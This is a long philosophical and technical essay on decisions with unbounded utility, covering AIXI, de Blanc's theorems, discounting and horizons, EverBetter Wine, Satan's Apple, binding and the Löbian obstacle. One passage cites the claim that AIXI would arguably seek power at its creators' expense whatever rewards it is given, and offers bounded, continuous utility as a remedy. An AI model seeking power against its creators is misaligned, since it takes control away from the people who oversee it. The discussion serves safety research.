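A fanatic might live much like other people concerned about the future. She would try to keep humanity safe, for the same reason Bostrom gave for ending world hunger. Beckstead and Thomas think that this overlap is substantial but that her reasons would be bizarre. She would want to prevent climate change mainly because people might later find a way to create infinite value, and only incidentally because billions of people would be better off. She would avoid smoking mainly to improve her chance of living until someone can make her immortal, and hardly at all to avoid the misery of lung cancer.

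The overlap between pursuing finite and infinite value might also end. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who have reached the limits of technology and are almost sure that infinite value is impossible. They can build an extremely good finite utopia or spend their resources looking for an infinite payoff. If they are fanatics, they will probably spend nearly everything on the search. Each failure will make them more confident that the search is hopeless, but that won't be a reason to stop unless they become completely certain, which may never happen.

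That case has only one infinite reward to pursue. In our own situation, almost any act might slightly raise the chance of one infinite good and slightly lower the chance of another. Suppose that funding a physics laboratory raises the chance of endless simulated lives by 1 in 10²⁰ and lowers the chance of another endless good by 1 in 10²¹. She should fund it if the two goods are equally large, but not if the second is more than ten times as large as the first. She has no way to measure probabilities this small, and she may not even know whether funding the laboratory raises or lowers them.

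A fanatic also has to consider that some infinite rewards are infinitely larger than others. On Ord's scale, a life whose days are worth 1, 3, 5, 7, ... has the value ω², and any positive real probability of it is better than a certainty of ω. If she is working towards an ordinary endless life, she should give that up for a one in a trillion chance of an endlessly improving one, and then give that up for a chance of ω³. There is no largest hyperreal number, so the theory gives her no final reward to aim for. It gives a definite answer only after she has listed the possible rewards and assigned each one a size and a probability.

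The philosophers Jackson and Rogers argue that finite consequences should matter only when the infinite ones balance. If the fanatic has exact probabilities, the infinite consequences will almost never balance, so the finite ones will almost never decide what she does. If her probabilities are vague, as they surely would be, she may be unable to say which of two acts has the better infinite prospects. Beckstead and Thomas worry that nearly every act would then be permissible, including giving the £1,500 to either charity or keeping it.

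## A learning machine that considers every computable world

A fanatic has to list every reward she might get and give each a probability. In 2000, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described an ideal machine, AIXI, that does this for every world a computer program could generate. No real computer could run AIXI exactly, but researchers use it as a model of a perfectly general learner.

AIXI acts in steps. At each step it takes an action and receives an observation and a number, the reward. It doesn't know which program generates these, so it considers all programs, drops those that contradict what it has seen, and gives each of the rest a weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the program's length in bits. A 20-bit program therefore gets 1,024 times the weight of a 30-bit one. At step *k*, the value of a plan is

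$$\sum_{q}2^{-\ell(q)}\,\bigl(r_k+r_{k+1}+\dots+r_m\bigr)$$

where the *r*'s are the rewards that the plan would earn in world *q*, and *m* is the last step that counts. AIXI follows the plan with the highest value. According to *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, the choice of *m* is the only non-trivial one that the definition leaves open.

As *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains, no other agent has a higher expected reward under these weights, although some unavoidably do better in particular worlds. If two possible worlds differ only in which first action leads to a reward of 1 forever and which leads to 0 forever, every agent does terribly in one of them.

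### Payoffs that outgrow their probabilities

Suppose we replace AIXI's reward with the number of happy lives, and set no limit on it. *The trouble with unbounded utility functions* describes a family of programs that no evidence can rule out. Each one plays back a recording of everything the machine has observed so far and then simulates a long happy life *f*(*m*) times, where *m* is now a number inside the program and *f* is some fast-growing function. Everything except *m* takes a fixed number of bits, *C*, and *m* takes about log₂ *m* bits. The program's weight is then 2^−*C*/*m*, and the whole family contributes

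$$2^{-C}\sum_{m}\frac{f(m)}{m}$$

to the expected number of lives. If *f*(*m*) = *m*, every term of the sum is 1, and it already diverges. If *f*(*m*) = 2ᵐ, the terms themselves grow:

| *m* | Relative weight | Lives | Weight × lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1,024 | 102 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 1,048,576 | 52,429 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 1.3 × 10²⁸ |

The recording may take a billion bits, which makes 2^−*C* extremely small, but multiplying an infinite sum by a fixed positive number cannot make it finite. The note itself uses a much faster-growing function, whose value at *m* = 3 is a tower of more than seven trillion 3s, each the exponent of the one below.

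The weights can't be exactly proportional to 1/*m*, because 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ... is infinite and probabilities must sum to 1. A program must also mark where *m* ends, which takes a few more bits and lowers the weights to something like 1/(*m*(log₂ *m*)²). These weights have a finite sum, but the expected number of lives still diverges.

These programs create the same lives whatever the machine does, so they would cancel out if the machine compared two acts world by world, as Colyvan's method does for gambles. But some slightly longer programs create the lives only if the machine presses a left button, and others only if it presses a right one. The differences between the two acts then include infinitely many positive and infinitely many negative terms, both growing in size, so the comparison fails.

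The note also discusses a leverage penalty, which lowers the probability of being in a position to affect a very large number of others. This might work if everyone who matters is an agent who could have been in that position. It wouldn't apply to worlds full of beings who can suffer or be happy but cannot act, so the penalty seems to require the unattractive view that only agents matter.

### De Blanc's theorems

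De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved a more general result. In his model, an agent feeds whole numbers into an unknown environment and gets whole numbers back. It has tested finitely many inputs and is considering a new one, *k*. The theorem assumes the following:

- The agent's hypotheses include every computable function that agrees with the tests so far.
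- Each of these functions has a positive probability, and some computable rule gives a positive lower bound on it.
- The agent's utility for outputs is unbounded, and its absolute value is at least as large as some computable function that is also unbounded.

Under these assumptions, the expected utility of trying *k* is undefined. If the utility function is computable, the expected utilities converge if and only if the function is bounded.

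To see why, number all programs and let *B*(*n*) be the largest output that any of the first *n* programs gives for input *k*. No computable function *F* can stay above *B*. If one did, a program could look up its own number *n* and output *F*(*n*), but *B*(*n*) would then be at least *F*(*n*), a contradiction. So *B* overtakes every computable function infinitely often.

For each program that gives an output for *k*, we can form the hypothesis that the environment agrees with all past tests and responds to any new input with something whose utility is at least as large, in absolute value, as the program's output. The rule in the second assumption gives a lower bound on the probability of each such hypothesis. One divided by this bound is a computable function of the program's number, so *B* exceeds it infinitely often. The probability times the absolute utility is therefore at least 1 for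 infinitely many hypotheses, and a series with infinitely many such terms can't converge.

*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extended this to agents that act repeatedly and care about the whole endless sequence of their perceptions. If utility has no computable upper limit, in a sense the paper defines, every policy's expected utility is either undefined or +∞. If it has no lower limit either, the expected utility is always undefined. The assumption de Blanc considers most questionable is that utility depends only on perceptions, which is like caring about your perceptions of your family instead of about your family.

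It is tempting to look for a counterexample by choosing the hypotheses carefully. Suppose hypothesis *i* has a probability of 3/4ⁱ and promises a utility of 2ⁱ. The probabilities add up to 1, the promises have no limit, and the expected utility is only

$$\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\frac{3}{4^i}\cdot 2^i=3$$

But this agent gives zero probability to nearly every computable world, which the theorem does not allow. If the fourth hypothesis is on the list, so is every computable function that matches it on the finitely many tested inputs and differs from it everywhere else. The agent would likewise need to give some probability to the laws of physics failing on one particular day next year. Many people would happily drop that hypothesis, but they would then need a principle for deciding which worlds to drop.

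We could also keep all the hypotheses but make each one less probable the larger the utilities it gives. For example, we could divide 2⁻ⁱ by 1 plus the largest absolute utility that hypothesis *i* gives for any of the first *i* inputs, and then rescale the results to add up to 1. Every expected utility is then finite. The theorem doesn't apply because no computable rule gives a lower bound on these probabilities. To calculate one, we would have to run the program until it produced its outputs, and some programs never finish. Oddly, two agents with the same evidence but different goals would then disagree about how likely a world is.

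De Blanc mentions uncomputable utility functions as another way to keep expected utility finite. His example is an agent that values a sequence of perceptions by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces it. He says the agent's expected utility is finite even though its utility is unbounded. This is true for the sample prior in his paper, where the *i*-th program has a weight of about 1/2ⁱ and produces a sequence with a complexity of at most about log₂ *i*, but not for weights like AIXI's. With those weights, a sequence that encodes the number *n* has a weight of at least about 1/(*n*(log₂ *n*)²) and typically a complexity of about log₂ *n*. Multiplying weight by complexity gives about 1/(*n* log₂ *n*), and the sum of these terms over all *n* is infinite.

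### Limited rewards and effective horizons

De Blanc thinks that the simplest solution may be to limit utility, and the theory of AIXI does this in two steps. Every reward lies between 0 and 1, and the reward at step *k* has a weight γ_k, with weights that have a finite sum. From step *t* on, the value of a stream of rewards is

$$V_t=\frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k r_k,\qquad \Gamma_t=\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k$$

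This value is never more than 1. A world with probability *p* can add at most *p* to the value of a plan, however many happy lives that world contains. This is a case of bounded utility, and it has the drawbacks that gambles with finite prizes reveal.

Hutter's early view, in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, was that discounting is "no real solution" because it effectively brings back a limited horizon. He considered giving the agent an enormous fixed lifespan instead, such as 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ steps, and was not sure whether the exact choice would matter.

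*General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) measures this hidden limit by the *effective horizon*, the number of next steps that contain half the remaining weight. With the usual geometric weights, γ_k = γᵏ, this horizon is ln 2/ln(1/γ), or about 69 steps for γ = 0.99, whatever the agent's age. With weights of 1/(*k*(*k* + 1)), the total weight from step *k* on is 1/*k*, so half of it lies in the next *k* steps.

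| Agent's age in steps | Horizon with γ = 0.99 | Horizon with 1/(*k*(*k* + 1)) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 69 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 69 | 1,000,000 |

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the horizon as the number of steps needed to cover a chosen share of the discount weight. With γ = 0.99, the next 459 steps carry 99 per cent of the weight, so an agent that acts once a second places almost all of it on the next eight minutes. For an agent that acts once a day to place half the weight on the next century, γ must be about 0.999981.

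A growing horizon removes the need to choose a timescale. Hutter finds this appealing and compares it to people, who at age *k* seldom plan for more than about the next *k* years. The growing horizon also gives a steadier view of the future. Suppose rewards come in ever longer runs: one 1, two 0s, three 1s, four 0s and so on. The long-run average is ½. With γ = 0.99, the value an agent assigns to its future keeps swinging between nearly 1, at the start of each long run of 1s, and nearly 0, at the start of each long run of 0s. With weights of 1/(*k*(*k* + 1)), the value settles at ½. Hutter proved that if the long-run average and the discounted value both converge, they converge to the same number, as long as the weights have a finite sum and never increase.

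### Keeping to a plan

An agent might be expected to change its plans if its horizon changes. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, worked out when this happens. Let dₜᵏ be the weight that an agent of age *k* gives to a reward at time *t*. The agent never changes its plans merely because it has got older exactly when, for every *k*, there is a factor αₖ such that

$$d_t^k=\alpha_k\,d_t^1\quad\text{for all } t\ge k$$

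The agent may rescale all its weights as it ages, but it must keep their ratios fixed. Geometric weights meet this condition, and they are the only ones that do so while depending solely on how long the agent has to wait for a reward. The weights 1/(*k*(*k* + 1)) also meet it if *k* is the agent's age when the reward arrives.

Many people prefer 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 dollars in 30 days, but when the time comes they take 100 dollars today over 110 tomorrow. An agent does the same if it multiplies each reward by 1/(*k*(*k* + 1)), where *k* is the waiting time in days, counting today as 1. In advance, the 110 dollars are worth 110/(32 × 33) = 0.104 and the 100 dollars are worth 100/(31 × 32) = 0.101. Thirty days later, they are worth 110/6 = 18.3 and 100/2 = 50. If *k* is instead the agent's age in days when it receives the reward, and the agent is 1 day old when it first chooses, the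 values stay at 0.104 and 0.101, and it waits for the 110 dollars. On its first day, this agent would take 100 dollars at once over 110 the next day, but it becomes more patient with age, as it expected to.

An agent that always looks a fixed number of steps ahead fails this consistency test, and in the worst case it postpones a reward forever. Small departures from consistency do little harm, however. Lattimore and Hutter proved a bound on how much reward an agent can lose through inconsistency. The bound depends on how much the weights change from step to step, so rounding errors in geometric weights reduce the reward very little.

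An agent that knows its weights on rewards will change can plan for this. In one example, an agent can take a reward of 4 now and nothing later, or take 1 now and then choose between 3 followed by 0 and 1 followed by 3. Its weights for the three steps are initially 2, 1 and 2, so taking the 4 is worth 8, the sequence 1, 1, 3 is worth 9, and 1, 3, 0 is worth 5. The agent would prefer 1, 1, 3, but at the second step its weights for the last two steps will be 3 and 1, and it will take the 3 instead. It should therefore take the 4 now.

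Consistency also matters for less idealised learning programs. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) reports experiments in which a time-consistent method for general weights learned faster and earned more reward than an earlier method that did not account for inconsistency.

### How long to explore

An agent has to decide how much reward to give up to learn. Suppose it gets 0.5 per step, but could get 1 per step forever after a 200-step investigation that yields no reward. With γ = 0.99, the investigation is worth 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.13, compared with 0.5 for carrying on, so the agent never investigates at any age. With weights of 1/(*k*(*k* + 1)), the investigation is worth *k*/(*k* + 200) at age *k*, so the agent will investigate once it is more than 200 steps old. If the investigation has a one in ten chance of success, and the agent otherwise goes back to getting 0.5 per step, it will wait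 until it is more than 2,000 steps old.

The growing horizon looks better here, but it makes a different standard impossible to meet. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011), Lattimore and Hutter asked whether any agent could learn to do well in every computable deterministic world. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every such world, the value of what it does approaches the best possible value. It is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the gap between the two approaches zero on average over time, which allows mistakes that become ever rarer. They proved that no agent meets the strong standard for any computable choice of weights, and that no computable agent meets even the weak one. An uncomputable agent can meet the weak standard with geometric weights, but no agent can meet it with weights of 1/(*k*(*k* + 1)), which produce the growing horizon.

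An agent with a growing horizon gives weight to discoveries that take a very long time to make. Suppose one action gives a reward of 0.5 and another gives slightly less, except that in some worlds, taking the second action at every step from *t* to 2*t* unlocks a reward of 1 forever. At time *t*, unlocking it is worth about 0.75. To rule out such a reward, the agent has to spend as long on the second action as it has already run, and keep repeating the test, because the reward might unlock only later. In a world without the hidden reward, these tests reduce its average reward by a fixed share. If it stops testing, it fails in a world that has one. With geometric weights, tests of a fixed length are enough, and the agent can space them further and further apart.

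I don't think this is a strong reason to prefer geometric weights, because each agent has to meet a standard based on its own weights.

The geometric agent can ignore a huge reward a thousand steps away and still count as optimal. Under both standards, an agent that has trapped itself in a world where every future reward is zero also counts as optimal from then on, since no action would do better.

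AIXI itself does not meet the weak standard, even with geometric weights. Hutter had conjectured that it would, but Laurent Orseau proved that it eventually stops exploring. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes an extreme case, the *dogmatic prior*, which assigns a high probability to AIXI receiving zero reward forever if it departs from some fixed policy. AIXI therefore never departs from that policy, so it never tests the prediction.

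Later work has done better by letting agents explore at random. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) constructs an agent that meets the strong standard with probability 1 and whose chance of exploring falls to zero. This is consistent with Lattimore and Hutter's impossibility proof, which covers only agents whose history fixes their next action. But the new agent needs an effective horizon that stays below some fixed limit. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) has a similar restriction, since it extends its results beyond geometric weights only to weights that shrink even faster. Neither result covers the weights 1/(*k*(*k* + 1)), because their effective horizon keeps growing.

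### Choosing a utility function for the machine

Suppose engineers build a machine for a world that might contain unlimited energy and computing power. If the machine values every extra happy life equally and considers every computable world, it has no expected values to compare. A real machine would evaluate only finitely many programs, so it would always have some total to act on. But in the example with 2ᵐ lives, the last program in the sum contributes about half the total. If odd-numbered programs reward the left button and even-numbered ones the right, the machine prefers whichever button the last program rewards, and slightly more computing time would reverse its preference.

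The engineers can limit the machine's utility instead of removing unlimited worlds from its model. The machine might still seek ever more resources, since these could make its maximum reward more secure. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, note that AIXI would arguably seek power at its creators' expense whatever rewards they gave it. They therefore replace the reward signal with a utility function that designers could specify directly, defined over whole histories of actions and observations.

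Their main condition is that the function must be *continuous*, meaning that if two histories agree for long enough, their utilities must be close. This guarantees that a best policy exists. It also implies that utility is bounded when there are finitely many possible actions and observations. If utility were unbounded, it would be unbounded among the histories that begin with some particular first step, then among those that continue with some particular second step, and so on. Together, these steps form an endless history with a finite utility. But however long a beginning we take from it, some histories that share that beginning have enormous utilities, which continuity rules out.

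A bounded utility function is not necessarily continuous. Suppose the utility of observing *N* happy lives is *N*/(*N* + 1). A history with no happy lives has a utility of 0, but another history can be identical for a million years, then contain a million happy lives, and have a utility of almost 1. The machine may then have no best policy, because it can always do better by waiting longer. Continuity requires events to make less and less difference to utility the later they happen, which reintroduces something much like discounting.

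Wyeth and Hutter also consider worlds whose programs produce observations for a while and then stop. No algorithm can identify all such programs in advance. Because the machine gives them some weight, its probabilities for what it will see next add up to less than one. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) treats the shortfall as the machine's chance of dying. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument for this interpretation and suggest treating the shortfall as ignorance about what comes next, for example by assuming the worst possible continuation.

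Whether an ending is treated as death or as ignorance can change what the machine does. In the paper's example, action 1 gives a reward of 1, and action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has a one in two chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The reward at step *t* is weighted by 1/2ᵗ, so always taking action 1 is worth 1. If an ending means death, always taking action 2 is worth 2/3, and the machine chooses action 1. If an ending means ignorance, and 1 is the lowest possible reward, the worst continuation still gives 1 at every step. Always taking action 2 is then worth 4/3, and the machine chooses action 2.

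The two readings are equivalent when the lowest possible reward is 0, because death and the worst continuation then both give 0. If death counts as 0 and the engineers subtract 3 from every reward, action 1 gives −2 and action 2 gives −1. Always taking action 1 is then worth −2 and always taking action 2 is worth −1/3, so the machine prefers the action likely to kill it.

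## When waiting always pays: choices with no best option

An immortal owns a bottle of wine that gets a little better every day. The philosopher John Pollock invented this example, which he called EverBetter Wine, for a 1983 paper on maximising expected value. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reprints his question: "When should we drink it?" On any given day, she would do better to wait until tomorrow. But if she waits every day, she never drinks the wine, and no option is worse.

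She knows how good the wine will be on every day, but the ranking of her options has no top.

### How far short she falls

How much this matters depends on whether the wine's quality has a limit. Its quality on day *n* could be 1 − 1/*n*, which stays below 1, or *n*, which grows without limit.

| Day of opening | Quality 1 − 1/*n* | Quality *n* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 100 |
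| 1,000 | 0.999 | 1,000 |
| Never | 0 | 0 |

In the bounded version, she can get within any small amount ε of the limit of 1 by opening the bottle on day 1/ε or later. If she opens it on day 100, she gives up at most 0.01 compared with any later day. In the unbounded version, day 100 is 900 units worse than day 1,000 and 999,900 units worse than day 1,000,000. No day is close to the best, because the value grows without limit.

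Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, draw the same distinction using an example in which God lets you choose any finite lifespan. If the value of a longer life has a limit, they think "pick a large number" is useful advice, though vague. If it has no limit, they give up on saying which choice is rational and only rank the choices. Asking for two years is more rational than asking for one, three is more rational than two, and so on, so every choice is less rational than some other.

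They also ask what could make a person name one number rather than another, and compare her to Buridan's ass, the donkey that stands between two equally good bales of hay and goes to one of them. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because the immortal, unlike the donkey, could have done better whatever she chose.

Wyeth and Hutter's continuity condition guarantees that a machine has a best policy. It excludes both kinds of wine because it requires that opening the bottle very late be worth hardly more than never opening it. A risk of losing the bottle can reduce the value of very late openings enough to meet this requirement.

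### A bottle that can break

Suppose the wine's quality on day *n* is *n*, and there is a 1 per cent chance each night that the bottle breaks. The expected value of planning to open it on day *n* is

$$V(n)=n\times 0.99^{\,n-1}$$

On day *n*, waiting one more day multiplies the quality by (*n* + 1)/*n* and the chance of still having the bottle by 0.99. On day 99 these effects cancel, because 100/99 × 0.99 = 1. Waiting raises the expected value before then and lowers it afterwards, so days 99 and 100 tie as the best, with an expected value of about 37. A discount factor of 0.99 a day would give the same numbers. With a nightly risk of 1 in 1,000, the best days would be 999 and 1,000.

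If the quality is 1 − 1/*n*, the same 1 per cent risk makes days 10 and 11 the best days to stop, with an expected value of about 0.82. She should stop much sooner in this case because little improvement remains after ten days.

But a risk does not always produce a best day to drink the wine. If the quality doubles every day, each day of waiting multiplies the expected value by 2 × 0.99 = 1.98, so waiting another day is always better. The same is true if the quality on day *n* is *n* and the nightly risk falls fast enough. With risks of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the bottle has a 50% chance of lasting forever, and the expected value of waiting grows without limit.

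She may also not know the risk. Suppose she considers every constant nightly risk between 0 and 1 equally likely. The chance that the bottle survives until day *n* is then 1/*n*. The longer it survives, the more confident she becomes that the risk is low. If the wine's quality on day *n* is *n*, opening it on any day has an expected value of *n* × 1/*n* = 1, so all plans that end with her drinking the wine are equally good.

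### A bargain and an apple

In a story from Arntzenius and colleagues, a man is in Purgatory, which is neither good nor bad. God offers him two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell. Heaven is as pleasant as Hell is unpleasant, so he accepts. As he leaves Hell the next evening, God offers him two more days in Heaven, on top of the two he is still owed, for one more day in Hell. He accepts again, and does so every evening after that.

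| Deals accepted | Days in Hell | Days in Heaven | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| All of them | Endless | 0 | −∞ |

The man judges each deal as if it were the last. A deal is good for him only if he eventually stops, but he never considers whether he will. Arntzenius and colleagues point out that the story omits facts he would need to choose well, such as whether God will return with another offer if he refuses one. These points explain his mistake but don't tell him when to stop.

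Their next story, Satan's Apple, removes the mistake. Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many numbered pieces. Eve may take any finite number of them without penalty, but if she takes infinitely many, God will expel her from the Garden. She cares most about staying, and after that about eating as much apple as possible. Satan asks her to consider piece 1. If she takes finitely many other pieces, adding piece 1 gives her more apple without penalty. If she takes infinitely many others, God will expel her anyway, so she may as well have piece 1 too. The same argument applies to every piece, so she takes them all and God expels her.

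Putting a limit on utility would not help Eve. If piece *n* is 1/2ⁿ of the apple, the first 20 pieces contain all but about a millionth of it. She can get almost everything she wants, and she loses it only by taking every piece.

Suppose Eve has to decide about all the pieces at once. Satan assumes that if taking a piece is better whatever else she does, the right overall choice must include that piece. Arntzenius and colleagues use the example of choosing an outfit to show why this is usually true. If your green trousers go better with everything than your other trousers do, the best outfit must include them, since any outfit without them could be improved. That argument requires a best outfit, and there always is one when the wardrobe is finite. But Eve has no best set of pieces, so she isn't required to take any particular piece. She should take some large finite number.

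### Binding oneself to a plan

Eve's problem is harder if she has to decide about the pieces one after another. Suppose she decides faster and faster, so that she gets through all of them in an hour. Arntzenius and colleagues say that what she should do depends on whether she can bind herself to a plan that she cannot later revise. If she can, she may commit to taking the first million pieces and no more, and the problem is the same as when she decides about all the pieces at once.

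An ordinary resolution won't be enough, because after a million pieces she will see that one more would give her more apple with no penalty, and she will have good reason to break it. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that if she is sure that taking a piece has no effect on her later choices, she is rationally required to take every piece. To make this easier to accept, they replace Eve with an endless row of advisers in separate cubicles, each of whom decides about one piece. No adviser can influence the others, so each does best for Eve by taking his piece. They think Eve loses the Garden because she cannot bind herself, which is not a failure of rationality.

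The philosopher Jamie Dreier pointed out that the binding has to be extremely reliable. Suppose Eve has sworn off all further pieces but still has an independent one-in-ten-million chance of taking each one. With infinitely many pieces left, she will take infinitely many of them with probability 1. She can avoid this only if the chance of a lapse shrinks from piece to piece fast enough for the chances to have a finite sum.

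A weaker commitment can be enough when there is no temptation to break it. In another of their examples, Fred has to say "0" or "1" on each of infinitely many occasions, and wins a prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects whether he wins, so he is always indifferent between the two. He says "0" every time and wins nothing. Arntzenius and colleagues think Fred was irrational if he failed to form an intention at the start to keep saying "1" when he could have. Unlike Eve, who has a reason to break her commitment at every piece, he would never have a reason to abandon that intention.

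Instead of binding herself, the immortal with the wine might try to predict her own behaviour. Suppose she lists every day on which she would open the bottle if it were still closed. On any given day, she should wait if a later day is on the list and open the bottle otherwise.

- If the list is empty, she has nothing to wait for and should open the bottle today, so today should be on the list.
- If the list has a last day, she should open the bottle the day after it if it is still closed, so that day should be on the list too.
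- If the list goes on forever, there is always a later opening to wait for, so she never opens the bottle and the list should be empty.

If she can't commit to a plan in advance and always does what looks best given what she expects to do later, she can't correctly predict her own choices, because no list of predictions would match what she would actually do.

### Is inability to bind a good excuse?

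Arntzenius and colleagues apply the same reasoning to bets. In a case from Vann McGee, a man tosses a coin until it lands tails and offers an endless series of bets on when the first tails will come.

| | Tails on toss 1 | Tails on toss 2 | Tails on toss 3 | Tails on toss 4 | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | +3 | | | | 1.50 |
| Bet 2 | −4 | +9 | | | 0.25 |
| Bet 3 | | −10 | +21 | | 0.125 |
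| Bet 4 | | | −22 | +45 | 0.0625 |
| All bets | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | |

Bet 5 loses 46 if the first tails comes on toss 4, and the later bets continue the pattern. Bet 1 also loses 1 if tails never comes. Every bet is favourable, but anyone who takes them all is certain to lose 1 dollar. A set of bets that are each acceptable to an agent but together sure to lose is called a *Dutch book*. Many philosophers treat being open to one as a sign of irrationality. This one works only against someone whose utility has no limit, because the stakes keep growing. The standard remedy is to limit utility, but Arntzenius and colleagues think the bettor should take only a finite number of the bets. They conclude that a Dutch book that needs infinitely many bets does not show that an agent is irrational.

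Their defence assumes that disaster is no reason to reject a decision rule if the rule leads to it only for agents who cannot bind themselves. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, argues that we should reject this assumption because it has surprising implications for several other debates in decision theory. Circular preferences illustrate the difficulty. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up where she started, with less money. Philosophers often use such a *money pump* to show that her preferences are irrational. But she too could have avoided the loss by binding herself to refuse the last swap. If Eve is excused because she cannot bind herself, it is hard to see why someone with circular preferences should not be excused for the same reason.

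According to *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, Eve's position is much like having circular preferences. She prefers one piece to none, two to one, and so on, but she prefers none to all of them. Someone could sell her the pieces one by one, at prices that shrink fast enough to have a finite total, and then charge her to take them all back. The paper considers whether Eve could solve the problem by binding herself to a choice, and also considers theories of how an agent's inclinations change as she deliberates. It concludes that if these solutions fail, money-pump arguments are invalid.

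This would also weaken the case against Lin, who pays for a pointless trip to swap St Petersburg tickets. But anyone who excuses her for this reason would also have to stop using money pumps to argue against circular preferences, and those arguments seem much more convincing.

### Leaving it to a successor

Eve gets into trouble because she can't control her later choices, but an agent can also get into trouble by trusting its later choices too much. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes a version of Eliezer Yudkowsky's *procrastination paradox*. An agent's only goal is to get a button pressed, no matter when. At each step it can press the button, or do nothing and face the same choice at the next step with its program unchanged. It reasons that if it does nothing now, at the next step it will either press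 the button or have found an argument that the button will still get pressed later. It concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so it does nothing. It reasons the same way at every later step, so the button never gets pressed.

Unlike the immortal with the wine, this agent has a best option, because pressing now is as good as pressing at any other time. If it cared even slightly about pressing sooner, it would have no argument for waiting. Its mistake is to accept a conclusion as true because its later self will have an argument for it. That argument relies on the argument of a still later self, and so on without end, and none of them presses the button.

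Fallenstein and Soares study this with an agent that has a default action, here pressing the button. It does something else only if it finds a formal proof that the alternative is at least as good. To justify waiting, it has to prove that its later self's proofs can be trusted. If both use the same theory *T*, the agent needs to prove in *T*, for the relevant statements φ, that

$$\text{if } \varphi \text{ is provable in } T,\ \text{then } \varphi \text{ is true.}$$

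A theorem Martin Löb published in 1955 shows that this can't be done safely. If one can prove in *T* that a statement φ is true whenever it is provable in *T*, one can also prove φ itself. When φ is "0 = 1", this makes *T* inconsistent, so the agent can prove anything.

An agent that uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, cannot prove that its later self's reasoning is sound, so it has no justification for waiting and presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares think this solves the paradox in ZFC. But the agent also cannot justify replacing itself with an improved version that uses ZFC, even when the replacement is obviously safe, a problem they call the *Löbian obstacle*. A good solution has to let agents trust their successors without letting them postpone pressing the button forever.

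### Limited trust

One partial solution is a finite series of theories. Let T₀ be ZFC, let T₁ be ZFC plus the assumption that whatever ZFC proves is true, and let each later theory add the same assumption about the one before it. An agent that uses T₇ can trust a successor that uses T₆, and so on down to T₀. It can justify seven rewrites, or put off pressing the button seven times, after which it must press it. Fallenstein and Soares find this unsatisfactory because a self-improving agent may need to rewrite itself any number of times.

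An endless series in which every theory proves the next one sound would remove the deadline, but it brings the paradox back. Yudkowsky (2013) presents a theorem, by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong, that all the theories in such a series have only *nonstandard models*, meaning that they can hold only in number systems that contain infinite numbers as well as 0, 1, 2 and so on. In such a system, "the button gets pressed on some day" can be true because the button gets pressed on a day with an infinite number, even if it is never pressed on an ordinary day. The agent's belief that the button gets pressed is therefore false, even though its beliefs are consistent.

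Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, avoided this by constructing an infinite series of theories that prove only true statements. The series supports only a weaker form of trust. Fallenstein and Soares use this result to let each agent trust its successor's proofs of claims that a check at a particular time could refute, such as "at no time does the agent destroy the world". No such check could refute "the button gets pressed at some time", because the button could still be pressed later. The argument for waiting therefore doesn't apply to an agent that trusts its successor only on claims that such a check could refute.

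To compare endless streams of reward, the agent has to put the comparison in this restricted form. If the rewards *u*ₜ from a new action and *v*ₜ from the default lie between 0 and 1, and the discount weights γₜ have a finite sum, the new action is at least as good exactly when

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma_t u_t+\sum_{t=T+1}^{\infty}\gamma_t\ \ge\ \sum_{t=0}^{T'}\gamma_t v_t\quad\text{for all } T \text{ and } T'$$

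The second sum is the most that the new action could still earn after step *T*. If the new action is worse, the inequality fails for some *T* and *T′*, and a finite calculation will show this. Without discounting, the agent could always say that the missing reward will come later.

*Vingean Reflection*, notes from a later workshop, lists other proposals that avoid both the obstacle and the paradox, but all of them restrict self-trust. Some agents have to rewrite themselves at every step so that their earlier versions can trust them. Others can trust exact copies of themselves only about some of their goals. Most of the designs also fail a simple test in which an agent proves a difficult theorem, writes it in a notebook and reads it a week later. The agent knows that it must have proved the theorem, but it can't conclude that the theorem is true. A commenter on the notes suggests that for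 every decision, some version of the agent should actually have done the checking, a condition that the agent with the button violates.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes a different proposal, which lets the successor look for proofs but not act on them. It also develops a less restrictive solution that uses a nonstandard kind of reasoning about what an agent may assert. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) presents two logics of knowledge and belief that avoid Löb's obstacle. But consistency alone would not make an agent press the button, since the theories in Yudkowsky's endless series can also be consistent.

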